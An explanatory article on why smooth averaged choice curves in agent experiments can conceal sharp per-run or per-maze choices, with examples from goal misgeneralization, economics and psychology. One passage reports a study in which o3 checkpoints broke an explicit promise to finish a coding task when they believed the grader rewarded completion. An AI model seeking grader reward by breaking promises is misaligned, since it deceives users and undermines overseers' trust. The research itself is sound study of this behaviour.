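# Sharp switches in single episodes and smooth averaged choice curves in agent behavior

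## What is a graded choice curve, and what could produce it?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts until it reaches some outcome. To find out which of two goals an agent pursues, researchers put both within its reach and record where it ends up. They can change one feature of the situation in steps, such as the distance to the first goal, and plot how often the agent ends at that goal. Sometimes the plot drops from nearly always to nearly never at one distance, but often it slopes down gradually, which makes it a graded choice curve.

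The slope may come from an agent that has a firm preference at either end and is undecided in the middle, where it picks a goal more or less at random. The same slope can also come from an agent that settles on one goal at the start of every run and sticks to it, and even from an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation.

### Why researchers pull two goals apart

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, giving it a numerical reward for the behavior its designers want. The agent may learn to earn that reward while pursuing a different goal. In the best-known demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end,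 so getting the coin and going right required the same moves. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

This can be worse than plain incompetence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which costs little. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it with great skill and piled up penalties, although it could observe every one of them. ("Goal" is a description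 of behavior here. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behavior amounts to doing the corresponding task well, whether or not the system represents that goal internally.)

Watching such an agent in its training situations would never have exposed the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a situation non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the unintended goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended one. To test the agent's goal, we need a situation where it could pursue the unintended goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one.

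Language models pose the same difficulty. A model that aims at whatever its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards behaves just like a model that aims at what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To separate the two aims, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty; others described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. The models were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set of documents and 9% after the second. An earlier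 checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time. One can guess what a typical run looked like from a rate of 87% or 9%, but not from a rate of 40%, which alone does not show whether the model was choosing at random in every run.

### A coin, an exit and a growing distance

Suppose an agent has learned to walk through small grid mazes, one square per step, and that in training a coin always lay on the exit square. An experimenter now puts the coin and the exit on different squares. The exit stays six steps from the start, and she moves the coin farther from the start with each test. A run ends when the agent reaches either one. The agent and all the figures for it are hypothetical.

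Coin-collection rates mean little unless the coin lies off the route to the exit. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent that ignores the coin and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes angling up or down, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent was picking up coins that happened to lie in its path, so its rate is not evidence of a weak interest in coins. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

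An *episode* is one complete run of the agent, from the starting square to the coin or the exit. An *instance* specifies the whole starting situation, which consists of the walls, the starting square, and the positions of the coin and the exit. The experimenter can run an instance as often as she likes, and the episodes can differ because the agent draws its actions using new random numbers each time. If she fixed those numbers too, every repeat would be identical and she would learn nothing new.

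The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At a fork it might put 70% on left and 30% on right, or everything on left. Policy and maze together fix the *choice probability* of an instance *i*:

p(*i*) = the probability that a run of instance *i* ends at the coin.

We can estimate the probability p(*i*) only by running the same maze repeatedly, because a single run yields just one outcome, a coin or an exit.

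A *sweep* is a series of tests in which the experimenter varies one quantity in steps. Say she places the coin at six distances, draws fifty fresh mazes for each distance, and runs every maze once:

| Steps to the coin | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes ending at the coin, out of 50 | 49 | 45 | 33 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Share | 98% | 90% | 66% | 40% | 16% | 4% |

The *averaged choice curve* plots the shares against distance. It is called averaged because each point pools fifty different mazes. The *threshold* is the distance at which the curve crosses one half and the preferred goal changes, here a little past seven steps. The narrower the range of distances over which the change happens, the greater the curve's *sharpness*. The change here spans most of the sweep, so this curve is not sharp.

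A test at a single distance would show only which goal the agent chooses there. A sweep over distances finds the point where the choice switches. In the coin maze, that point shows how much extra walking the agent will do for a coin when an exit is six steps away. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses the same idea to find out what an agent has learned about how likely an outcome is. The agent chooses between the goal that the outcome occurs at most *r* times in *n* trials and the goal that it occurs more than *r* times. As *r* rises from 0 to *n*, an optimal agent switches from the second goal to the first once *r* passes the median number of occurrences, so the switch reveals the agent's estimate. With an imperfect agent, the switch only narrows the median to a range. Varying one quantity at a time matters because if the coin and the exit both moved, we couldn't tell which change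 had caused the switch.

In practice, it is hard to change only one quantity at a time. Moving a coin from six steps away to eight also changes its direction from the start, the number of turns on the way and the walls around it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues came fairly close when they tested trained agents, whose intended goal was a piece of cheese, on 122 levels with the same walls and starting square and only the cheese in a different place. A common alternative is to pool results over many layouts. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put pairs of objects in mazes and measured an agent's preference within each pair as the fraction of 100 episodes in which it reached each object first. They then gave every object a score, such that the probability of choosing one over another rises smoothly with the difference in scores. For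 about 90% of new pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The scores summarise frequencies over many mazes well, but they don't establish that the agent was choosing at random in any one maze.

### Where the variation could enter

At eight steps, twenty of the fifty episodes ended at the coin and thirty at the exit. The possible explanations for this split differ on where the variation between episodes came in.

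The gradation may arise at each choice. On the *stochastic-policy reading*, the agent chooses at random, with graded probabilities, in every maze. As the coin gets farther away, the policy gradually shifts probability from steps toward the coin to steps toward the exit, so the averaged curve also changes gradually.

The randomness could also enter only once per episode. On the *episode-level mixture reading*, something random settles the goal early, and the agent then pursues that goal consistently. In an agent with memory, this could be a chance event in the first moments that the agent remembers for the rest of the episode. A language model might write a plan, with some randomness in the choice of words, and then carry it out. Distance changes the probability that each goal is chosen but has no further effect once the goal is fixed.

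The difference may instead lie in the mazes. On the *uncontrolled-features reading*, the mazes differ in features that the experimenter did not record, and these features determine the agent's choice in each one. For example, the agent might walk ten steps for a coin if the route to it begins upward, but only six if it begins downward. Each type of maze then has its own sharp threshold. At eight steps, the agent takes the coin in every maze of the first type and in none of the second, so a 40% share means that 40% of the mazes were of the first type. Psychologists know this effect from learning curves, where sudden discoveries by different subjects at different times average out to a gradual climb, as *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes.

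Research on human choice makes similar distinctions. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) names two sources of randomness in choice data: different people choose differently, or the same person chooses differently when facing the same problem again. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) cites reversal rates of 20 to 30% on repeated choices, and close to 50% for some tasks. It also distinguishes models in which a person has fixed values but acts on them by a random rule from models in which the person picks a strategy at random and then follows it deterministically. The parallel with agents is imperfect because a person choosing between two lotteries makes only one decision, so randomness at each choice is equivalent to randomness once per episode. The two can produce different behavior in a maze, where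 an agent makes a decision at every square.

Now let the experimenter take a single maze from the fifty, with the coin at eight steps, and run it ten times.

If the stochastic-policy reading is right and this maze is typical, about four of the ten runs should end at the coin. With a choice probability of 40%, the count will fall between two and six about 90% of the time. The routes may look untidy because the agent samples a new action at every step. In one run, it might walk three squares toward the coin, then turn back and leave by the exit. But if the policy is random at only one fork and deterministic everywhere else, every route will be direct.

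Under the episode-level mixture reading, the count is still about four out of ten, but each run goes straight to its goal. Once the goal is settled, an observer who knew it could predict the choice at each later fork and how the episode ends.

The uncontrolled-features reading predicts that the agent will go to the coin in all ten runs or to the exit in all ten. The agent may vary its route where two paths are equally short, but not its goal. An experimenter who tested only this maze would conclude that the agent has a fixed preference at eight steps. The next maze, also with the coin at eight steps, might give the opposite result in all ten runs.

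All of this concerns one trained agent whose network no longer changes. Shah and colleagues point out that random initialization helps determine which of several equally good solutions training reaches, so separately trained agents can have different goals.

More than one of these readings can be true at once. Of the fifty mazes at eight steps, fifteen might send the agent to the coin every time and twenty-five to the exit every time, while in the remaining ten it goes either way with equal probability. On average that gives twenty coins in fifty, the same 40% as before. Within those ten mazes the agent could waver along the way, commit at the start, or do something in between. In an in-between case, a chance step toward the coin leaves it one square nearer, which makes another step toward it more likely. Chance still affects every step, but the outcome is nearly settled after three or four.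 To find out how much of the variation comes from differences between mazes, from the start of a run, and from later steps, the experimenter needs more than the fifty single runs behind each point of her curve.

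## Why can the averaged curve not tell the three readings apart?

Each point on the experimenter's curve pools fifty mazes that she ran once each. Let q(*s*) be the probability that a run in a randomly drawn maze, with the coin *s* steps away, ends at the coin. Then

q(*s*) = the average of p(*i*) over all mazes *i* with the coin at *s* steps,

and, as with the 40% share at eight steps, very different sets of choice probabilities can have the same average. It is less obvious that the match can hold at every distance at once, so that all three readings produce the same curve from end to end.

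### Three ways to the same curve

Take the stochastic-policy reading first. A common rule for choosing at random with graded probabilities is *softmax*, which gives each option a probability proportional to e^(value/*t*). The number *t* is the temperature. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost evenly, and near zero it almost always takes the more valuable option. Suppose that each maze has a single fork, that the coin is worth *C* and the exit *E*, and that every step costs 1. Going for the coin is then worth *C* − *s*, going for the exit six steps away is worth *E* − 6, and softmax gives

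P(coin) = e^((*C* − *s*)/*t*) / [e^((*C* − *s*)/*t*) + e^((*E* − 6)/*t*)] = 1 / [1 + e^((*s* − *m*)/*t*)], with *m* = 6 + *C* − *E*.

This is a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that here falls with distance and crosses one half at *s* = *m*. With *m* = 7.3 and *t* = 1.5, it gives 97, 90, 70, 39, 14 and 4% at the six distances of the sweep. The experimenter observed 98, 90, 66, 40, 16 and 4%. With only fifty runs, chance alone typically moves a share near one half by about seven points, so the curve fits her data very well. She might well conclude that the agent values the coin at 1.3 steps more than the exit and chooses between them with a temperature of 1.5.

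On the uncontrolled-features reading, each maze has its own fixed threshold. If these thresholds follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution with center *m* and scale *t*, the share of mazes with a threshold above *s* is 1 / [1 + e^((*s* − *m*)/*t*)], the same curve that softmax gave. Here *t* measures how much the thresholds differ between mazes and is not a temperature. With the same numbers as before, including *t* = 1.5, half of all mazes have thresholds between 5.7 and 8.9 steps.

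In the episode-level mixture reading, the agent starts each run by drawing a limit, the longest distance it will walk for a coin in that run. If it draws the limit from the same logistic distribution, compares it with the distance to the coin and never reconsiders, it again goes to the coin with probability 1 / [1 + e^((*s* − *m*)/*t*)].

All three readings can reproduce any curve q(*s*), logistic or not. A stochastic policy reproduces it if the probability of pursuing the coin is q(*s*) in every maze. An agent that settles its goal once per episode reproduces it by drawing a number *U* evenly between 0 and 1 at the start and pursuing the coin if *U* is at most q(*s*). In the uncontrolled-features reading, *U* belongs to the maze instead of the episode, and some unrecorded feature of the layout replaces the random number. If q(*s*) falls steadily with distance, each maze then has exactly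 one threshold.

More data of the same kind won't distinguish the three readings. Under each one, a run in a freshly drawn maze at eight steps ends at the coin with probability q(8), independently of the other runs. If q(8) is 40%, the number of coins in fifty runs has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 3.5 under all three readings. Both the curve and the scatter around it are therefore the same, and running more mazes would only measure the curve more precisely.

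### When the agent is only partly random

An agent may be somewhat random in each maze while the mazes also differ. This case is easy to work out if both kinds of variation follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The threshold θ(*i*) of maze *i* varies between mazes with mean *m* and standard deviation *b*. In each run, chance shifts the threshold by ε, which has mean zero and standard deviation *a*. The agent goes to the exit if *s* is greater than θ(*i*) + ε. The shift can represent either a limit that the agent draws at the start of the episode or a random choice at the fork, since both have the same effect on the outcome.

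Write Φ(*x*) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*. In a single maze, the share of runs that end at the exit is Φ((*s* − θ(*i*))/*a*), a smooth curve centered on that maze's own threshold. To pool the mazes, note that θ(*i*) + ε is the sum of two independent normal variables. Its mean is *m* and its variance is *a*² + *b*², so

share of all episodes ending at the exit = Φ((*s* − *m*) / √(*a*² + *b*²)),

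and the remaining episodes end at the coin. The experimenter can estimate *m* and the square root from her curve, but she cannot recover *a* and *b* separately.

Consider three agents in larger mazes, where *m* is 20 steps:

| *a* (within a maze) | *b* (between mazes) | Spread of the pooled curve | Exit share at 25 steps, pooled | Steps over which a single maze goes from 10% to 90% exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
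| 5 | 0 | 5 | 84% | 12.8 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 84% | 0 (one jump) |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 84% | 7.7 |

When the coin is 25 steps away, the agent with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0 leaves by the exit in 84% of runs in every maze. The agent with *a* = 0 and *b* = 5 always leaves by the exit in 84% of the mazes and always takes the coin in the others. For the agent with *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the exit rate depends on the maze. It leaves by the exit in 95% of runs in a maze with the average threshold of 20, and in 16% of runs in a maze with a threshold of 28. All three agents have the same pooled curve, as does any other agent with *a*² + *b*² = 25.

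A sharp pooled curve would be more informative than a gradual one, because neither *a* nor *b* can be larger than √(*a*² + *b*²). If the pooled curve had a spread of half a step, the agent would have to be nearly consistent within each maze and the mazes would have to be nearly alike. The ends of a gradual curve are also informative, even if nothing is normally distributed. When the average choice probability is 98%, as it seems to be at two steps, no more than 4% of the mazes can have a choice probability of one half or less, because more would pull the average below 98%. There is no such limit in the middle of the curve, where an average of 50% could come from a probability of one half in every maze, or from a probability of 1 in half the mazes and 0 in the rest.

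### The same problem in economics

Economists face this difficulty whenever they see each person choose only once. De Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, consider people who decide whether to take up a treatment, such as a place in a program, under different policies, such as a reminder or no reminder. We can describe each person by a probability of enrolling under each policy, or by a fixed decision under each policy that may differ from other people's. They prove that in a static cross-section, where each person appears once, the two descriptions generate the same set of average enrollment rates and average outcomes.

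Their proof uses the same device as the number *U* above. For a person who enrolls with probability *p*, they draw a random number and assign a fixed decision to enroll if the number is at most *p*. The converse is almost immediate because a fixed decision is already a probability of zero or one. De Paula and Tamer connect the result to a remark by the economist Daniel McFadden. He observed in 1976 that a subject who draws new preferences before every choice is equivalent to an experimenter who draws subjects with different but fixed preferences.

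In the coin maze, the mazes correspond to people and the distance to the coin corresponds to the policy. Moving the coin from six steps to eight lowers the coin share from 66% to 40%. If each maze has a fixed threshold, the move changes the outcome in 26% of the mazes and has no effect in the rest. If the agent's choices are stochastic, the move may instead lower the choice probability by 26 points in every maze. An experimenter looking for what the "switching" mazes have in common would then be studying a group that doesn't exist. De Paula and Tamer make the same point about people. Someone whose probability of enrolling rises from 40% to 60% has responded partially and does not belong to a distinct class of people whom the policy converts.

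The equivalence they describe applies to averages in one-shot data like this. They state that it may not hold for repeated choices, which is why it is worth running the same maze again.

### What several pairs of options can rule out

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) starts from the same ambiguity. If option A gets 60% of the choices against option B, each person may be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60% of the people may always choose A and the rest always B. Economists often analyze pooled data as if a single noisy person had made all the choices, with probabilities that depend only on the values of the two options. Softmax, which economists call *logit*, is one rule for setting those probabilities.

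With three options, we can test the assumption of a single noisy chooser. If the chooser usually prefers A to B and B to C, then A and C must be at least as far apart in value as A and B or B and C. The share of choices favoring A over C should therefore be at least as large as both the share favoring A over B and the share favoring B over C.

Si checked this on an experiment by John Clithero, in which 31 people chose once between the members of every pair from a set of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's in 84% of choices, and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58%. A single noisy chooser would then have to prefer KitKat to Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time, but the figure was only 61%. Perhaps people find a chocolate bar and a fruit candy hard to compare and so choose between them more randomly. However, a population in which nobody ever chooses at random gives the same three figures:

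| Fixed ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Of the 680 possible triples of snacks, 42% broke the rule for a single noisy chooser. Differences between people could account for every violation. There was also direct evidence of such differences, because participants had compared each snack with a reference candy, 3 Musketeers, ten times. Of the 31 participants, 26 never changed their answer for either Fruit Snacks or M&M's. Nine of these 26 put Fruit Snacks above the reference candy and M&M's below it, and six did the opposite. Most of the variation on these two questions therefore lay between people, but this could not have been inferred from the single choices.

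Pooled shares across several pairs can still rule out a mixture of people with fixed rankings. Anyone with a fixed ranking of three options agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in any mixture of such people the three shares must add up to between 1 and 2. The snack shares are within this range, at 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81. Suppose instead that A beats B in 90% of choices, B beats C in 90%, and A beats C in only 60%, so C beats A in 40%. The sum is then 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, and no mixture of fixed rankings could produce these shares. Si shows that adding noise cannot explain them either, as long as each person's choice probabilities depend only on the values of the options. Something about A and C must make them harder to compare than the other pairs.

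Pooled data can also rule out a single noisy chooser. If two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no single preference order fits, however noisy the choices. Three equal groups, each with a different fixed ranking, can produce exactly these proportions.

An experimenter could try this on a maze agent by adding a third object, such as a key, and testing all three pairs. She would have to assume that each maze keeps its ranking of the objects when a key replaces a coin, which is doubtful if the agent's choice depends on where the objects are. Her original sweep can't provide this test because it has only a coin and an exit, and any share from 0 to 100% is possible for a single pair. Adding more goals would not necessarily settle the matter either. Si proves that with up to six options, people who never choose at random can reproduce every set of pairwise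 shares that a mixture of noisy value-based choosers can produce. With seven options, they can no longer reproduce all of them.

### Averaged learning curves

Psychologists encountered this problem when they plotted performance against practice. Averaging a group's scores trial by trial usually produces a smoothly rising curve, which may not show how each individual learns. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, trace objections to inferring individual learning from such averages back to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted that researchers study each animal as an individual. In 1956 William Estes warned that an average curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves, a warning psychologists still cite.

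*One Giant Leap for Categorizers* simulated fifty learners, each working through 100 blocks of six trials. Every learner performed near chance until one block, then jumped to nearly perfect accuracy. The jump came at a different point for different learners, with a mean of block 50 and a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The group curve rose gradually across the whole session, although no learner had improved gradually. In the terms used above, almost all of the spread was *b*.

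To recover the jumps, the same work aligns the learners by the block in which each began a long run of at least 83% correct, then averages their scores. Psychologists call the result a *backward learning curve*. When people learned to sort striped patterns into two categories, the backward curve rose from 56% correct to 97%, with nearly all of the rise between two successive blocks. This alignment can create a jump where none occurred, because the block just before the run is by definition a poor one. In further simulations, this distortion was close to zero for scores like these.

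Lining up the mazes too would mislead the experimenter if she ran each distance only once. She would keep each maze's walls fixed, move only the coin, and mark the distance at which the agent first chose the exit. Even if the agent chose between coin and exit at random with equal odds at every distance, the lined-up data would show only coins before the mark and an exit at the mark. The method works for the human learners because each block contains six trials and the run of good blocks is long.

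In animals, too, smooth group curves have hidden fast changes in individuals. Honeybees learn to extend their mouthparts at an odor that signals sugar. In *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, Pamir, Szyszka and colleagues (2014) examined 3,298 bees from 25 data sets. Under standard training, about 54% of the bees that ever responded did so after a single pairing of odor and sugar, and once a bee had started, it responded on about 86% of later trials. The researchers then shuffled the responses in one data set among the bees, separately for each trial. Every trial kept its share of responses, so the average curve stayed the same. But the shuffled "bees" no longer tended to keep responding once they had begun, and far fewer of them never responded.

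Language model training offers a recent parallel. The loss curve, which tracks how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment), is mostly smooth. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) splits the loss into the contributions of groups of similar examples and finds frequent breakthroughs that the total conceals. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) examines single tokens in context and finds drops in loss confined to short stretches of training, at widely different times. The curves it displays were chosen for their clear signal, so they illustrate the pattern better than they show how common it is.

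All these curves have time or practice on the horizontal axis. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* gives an example closer to a sweep, with problem difficulty on that axis. Five people's error rates rise equally steeply, but each starts to rise at a different difficulty. The averaged curve looks like none of the individual curves. With distance to the coin in place of difficulty, and mazes in place of people, this example describes the agent with both *a* and *b* above zero.

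A smooth average does not always come from sudden jumps in the individual curves. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analyzed 25,280 individual curves from an online training program, each with 500 scores on one of four cognitive tasks. A single smooth function fitted the averages almost perfectly. The individual curves most often needed two or three smooth pieces, with gradual improvement within each. At 78% of the joins, performance dropped at first, and then the new piece usually overtook the old one within fifty exercises, as would be expected if people were switching to a better strategy that they had yet to practice. After measurement noise was subtracted, the single smooth function still explained 86% of the variation in individual learning, compared with 91% for the pieces, so the individual curves were not just flat steps separated by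 jumps.

Results from animals are mixed too. Harris fitted curves to individual rats' trial-by-trial responses and found that responding often began late but then increased relatively gradually. In *Emergence of complex dynamics of choice due to repeated exposures to extinction learning*, pigeons stopped receiving food for a choice that had earned it before. They changed their behavior abruptly, within the first five trials, in 39% of sessions, and smoothly in several others. Moore and Kuchibhotla argue that learning has a sudden part and a slow part. Mice in their experiments had to lick for water at one tone and hold back at another. Early in training, the mice told the tones apart better on occasional trials with no reward available than on rewarded trials, which suggests that they had learned the rule quickly but took longer to act on it consistently.

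An experimenter who distrusts her averaged curve still can't assume that every maze has a sharp threshold, because individual mazes may have gradual curves that are steeper than the averaged one.

### Does the shape of the curve help?

Knowing whether the averaged curve is logistic or normal would not favor any of the three readings, because each can produce either form. The two forms are also hard to distinguish. When they are scaled to match as closely as possible, they differ by less than one percentage point everywhere, and the experimenter would need about 2,500 runs at each distance just to bring the standard error near the midpoint down to one point.

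A plateau in the curve looks more promising as evidence of fixed thresholds. If thresholds are fixed, the curve falls steeply at distances where many mazes have their thresholds and stays flat where none do. For example, the agent discussed earlier has a threshold of ten steps when the route to the coin begins upward and six when it begins downward. If the route begins upward in 40% of the mazes, the coin share is 100% up to six steps, 40% from there to ten, and zero beyond. This plateau gives some reason to suspect two groups of mazes, since the softmax agent could not produce it because its preference for the coin weakens with every additional step.

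But other random agents could produce the same shelf. For example, an agent might see a coin only within six steps. When it sees none, it explores the coin's corridor with probability 0.4 and turns back to the exit if it has found nothing after ten steps. Its curve has a shelf at the same height, yet at eight steps the choice probability is 0.4 in every maze.

The honeybee data show the same ambiguity. Pamir and colleagues found that a group's curve levels off at roughly the share of bees that ever respond, multiplied by the rate at which those bees respond once they have begun. In one data set these figures were about 80% and 88%, which gives a plateau of about 70%. A group of identical bees that each responded on 70% of trials would level off at the same height. The researchers needed a record of each bee over several trials to tell that some never responded.

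A smooth curve without a plateau can also come from a mix of different kinds of maze. Suppose two equally common types of maze have normally distributed thresholds with the same standard deviation. The combined distribution has a dip in the middle only if the two centers are more than two standard deviations apart. If the centers are at six and ten steps and the standard deviation within each type is two steps or more, there is no dip, and the pooled curve falls in a single smooth S.

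## What does running the same instance many times show?

At eight steps, the experimenter ran fifty mazes once each, and twenty of the runs ended at the coin. She could run the same fifty mazes again. If the agent goes to the coin with probability 0.4 in every maze, both runs of a maze will end at the coin with probability 0.4² = 0.16 and at the exit with probability 0.6² = 0.36. The two outcomes should then match in 52% of the mazes, or about 26. If features of each maze fix the choice, the outcomes will match in all fifty. The coin share stays near 40% in both cases, so she can distinguish the two kinds of agent only by comparing the outcomes maze by maze.

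### Setting up the test

The experimenter runs each instance several times and changes only the random numbers that the agent uses to sample its actions. If the maze also produces random events, such as the movements of an obstacle, she reuses the *environment seed*, the number from which the program generates those events. Otherwise the obstacle might block the way to the coin in some runs, and she would mistake the effect of its movements for randomness in the agent.

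For a language model, the instance is the exact prompt, including the order of the options. A model that always picks the first of two options will choose the same goal every time if the order is fixed, but if the experimenter shuffles the options before every run, it will choose each goal about half the time and seem to choose at random. Including the current time in the prompt could also make choices vary between runs, so it is worth saving the full input of every run and checking that the copies are identical.

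Each run should use the same sampling temperature as the original sweep and start with an empty memory. If every repeat agrees, the experimenter should first check her setup, because a reused sampling seed or a stored answer would also produce perfect agreement. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared repeated answers from many language models and found that Llama models run with the program vLLM varied less than expected, probably because of faulty settings.

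The share of a maze's runs that end at the coin estimates p(*i*), and the experimenter can plot these shares in a histogram. On the uncontrolled-features reading, every maze falls at 0 or 1. If every maze instead has a choice probability of 0.4, the shares form a single peak around 0.4. With ten runs per maze, chance alone gives the shares a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so some mazes will show 20% and others 60% even though their choice probabilities are the same.

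A researcher can test each maze separately by moving only the coin, running the agent ten times at each coin position, and drawing one choice curve per maze. If the agent has a fixed threshold in each maze, each curve drops suddenly, at a distance that differs between mazes. An agent that is equally random everywhere produces the same gradual slope in every maze.

Repeated runs also show whether the 26-point fall in the coin share between six and eight steps comes from complete switches in some mazes or from a partial change in all of them. The fall in a maze's choice probability, *r*, averages 0.26. The average of *r*² is also 0.26 if some mazes switch completely and the rest don't change, but about 0.07 (0.26²) if all of them change equally. A result of de Paula and Tamer implies that two runs of each maze at each distance are enough to estimate the average of *r*² if there are many mazes.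 If this average is larger than the average of *r*, some values of *r* must be negative. In those mazes, the agent was more likely to choose the coin at eight steps than at six, perhaps because the coin's new square lay on its usual route to the exit.

If no *r* is negative, an average *r*² equal to the average *r* would mean that *r* is 0 or 1 in every maze. This would not prove that the agent's choices are fixed, because *r* is also 0 in a maze where the agent goes to the coin with probability 0.4 at both distances.

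### Splitting the variation

Score a run 1 if it ends at the coin and 0 if it ends at the exit. Write E[…] for an average over mazes, and mean(p) for the average choice probability. A single run in a randomly drawn maze then has variance mean(p)(1 − mean(p)), as any outcome does that is either 1 or 0. This variance is the sum of two parts:

mean(p)(1 − mean(p)) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p).

E[p(1 − p)] is the variance between runs of the same maze, averaged over mazes. Var(p) is the variance of the choice probability from one maze to another. To verify the equation, note that E[p(1 − p)] = mean(p) − E[p²] and Var(p) = E[p²] − mean(p)², so E[p²] cancels when we add them. (Entropy splits in the same way, with bits in place of variance.)

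The averaged curve gives only the left side of the equation. A second run supplies what is missing. Two independent runs of one maze both end at the coin with probability p² and both end at the exit with probability (1 − p)², and these add up to 1 − 2p(1 − p). The average over mazes is the *repeat agreement*:

A = 1 − 2E[p(1 − p)].

Take three agents that each choose the coin in 60% of all runs over ten mazes:

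| Choice probability of the coin | Variance within mazes | Variance between mazes | Share between mazes | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in all ten mazes | 0.24 | 0 | 0% | 0.52 |
| 1 in six mazes, 0 in four | 0 | 0.24 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 in five mazes, 0.3 in five | 0.15 | 0.09 | 37.5% | 0.70 |

De Paula and Tamer use the share of variance between individuals as an index of how far each person's choices are fixed, and prove that two observations per person under the same policy are enough to determine it in a large population. The index is also the correlation between two runs of the same maze. If the agent in the last row goes to the coin, the maze is probably one with p = 0.9, and the next run of that maze ends at the coin 75% of the time. If the agent goes to the exit, the next run ends at the coin 37.5% of the time. The difference is again 37.5 points.

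Repeat agreement is harder to compare across a sweep because its lowest possible value depends on the coin share. At two steps, where the coin share was 98%, an agent that chose at random with that probability in every maze would still make the same choice in 96% of pairs of runs. High agreement at the ends of the curve therefore doesn't show that the choice is fixed. The index corrects for this, but the experimenter will learn most by putting her extra runs near the middle of the curve, where A has the widest possible range.

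### The double-pass method

Psychologists who study perception run the same test on people and call it the *double-pass method*. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, Neri (2015) asked people which of two brief displays contained a faint striped patch under random visual noise. In some blocks of 100 trials, the last fifty repeated the first fifty in a new order, with identical noise in each display.

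*External noise* is random variation in the stimuli, and *internal noise* is random variation within the observer. Only the internal noise changes when the same stimulus is repeated, so how often the observer's answers differ shows how large it is. Researchers usually express internal noise as a multiple of the external noise.

In the experimenter's sweep, the differences between mazes play the part of external noise. When thresholds and chance shifts are both normally distributed, the ratio of internal to external noise is *a*/*b*. Repeated runs reveal this ratio, which the averaged curve could not. With the coin at the average threshold, repeat agreement is

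A = 1/2 + arcsin(*b*²/(*a*² + *b*²))/π,

with the arcsine in radians. The three agents that shared one pooled curve now come apart. Agreement is 50% for the agent with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0, 100% for the agent with *a* = 0 and *b* = 5, and 72% for the agent with *a* = 3 and *b* = 4.

Calculating a noise ratio from repeat agreement requires a model of how the observer chooses. Neri (2018), in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, assumes that the observer scores each of two stimuli and picks the one with the higher score, and that a single late source of noise can represent all the randomness in the process. The noise ratio may be wrong if these assumptions fail, but repeat agreement doesn't depend on them because it is only a count.

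Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri (2012), in *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?*, applied the method to a task in which people see a string of letters and say whether it is a word. In a large Dutch experiment, 39 participants had seen the 500 strings of their first block again in their fiftieth, for most of them several weeks and more than 20,000 trials later. They gave the same answer to about 83% of the strings, although researchers had usually treated these answers as fixed because a person either knows a word or doesn't. Agreement was 90% for non-words and 76% for words, and it approached chance for the rarest words. The overall 83% therefore combines strings with nearly fixed answers and strings on which people were almost guessing, so it helps to plot instances separately.

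The internal noise in this task was about 0.6 times the external noise, so the strings account for about three quarters of the variance in the evidence behind the answers. Diependaele and colleagues compare this ratio with an average of 1.35 across a range of perceptual tasks, at which the stimuli would account for only about a third. They attribute much of the difference to easier stimuli, since the most accurate participants were also the most consistent.

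The long gap between passes kept people from remembering their first answers, though practice still made them slightly more accurate on words, by 5%. A trained agent whose memory starts each run empty can repeat an instance immediately, without learning anything from the first run.

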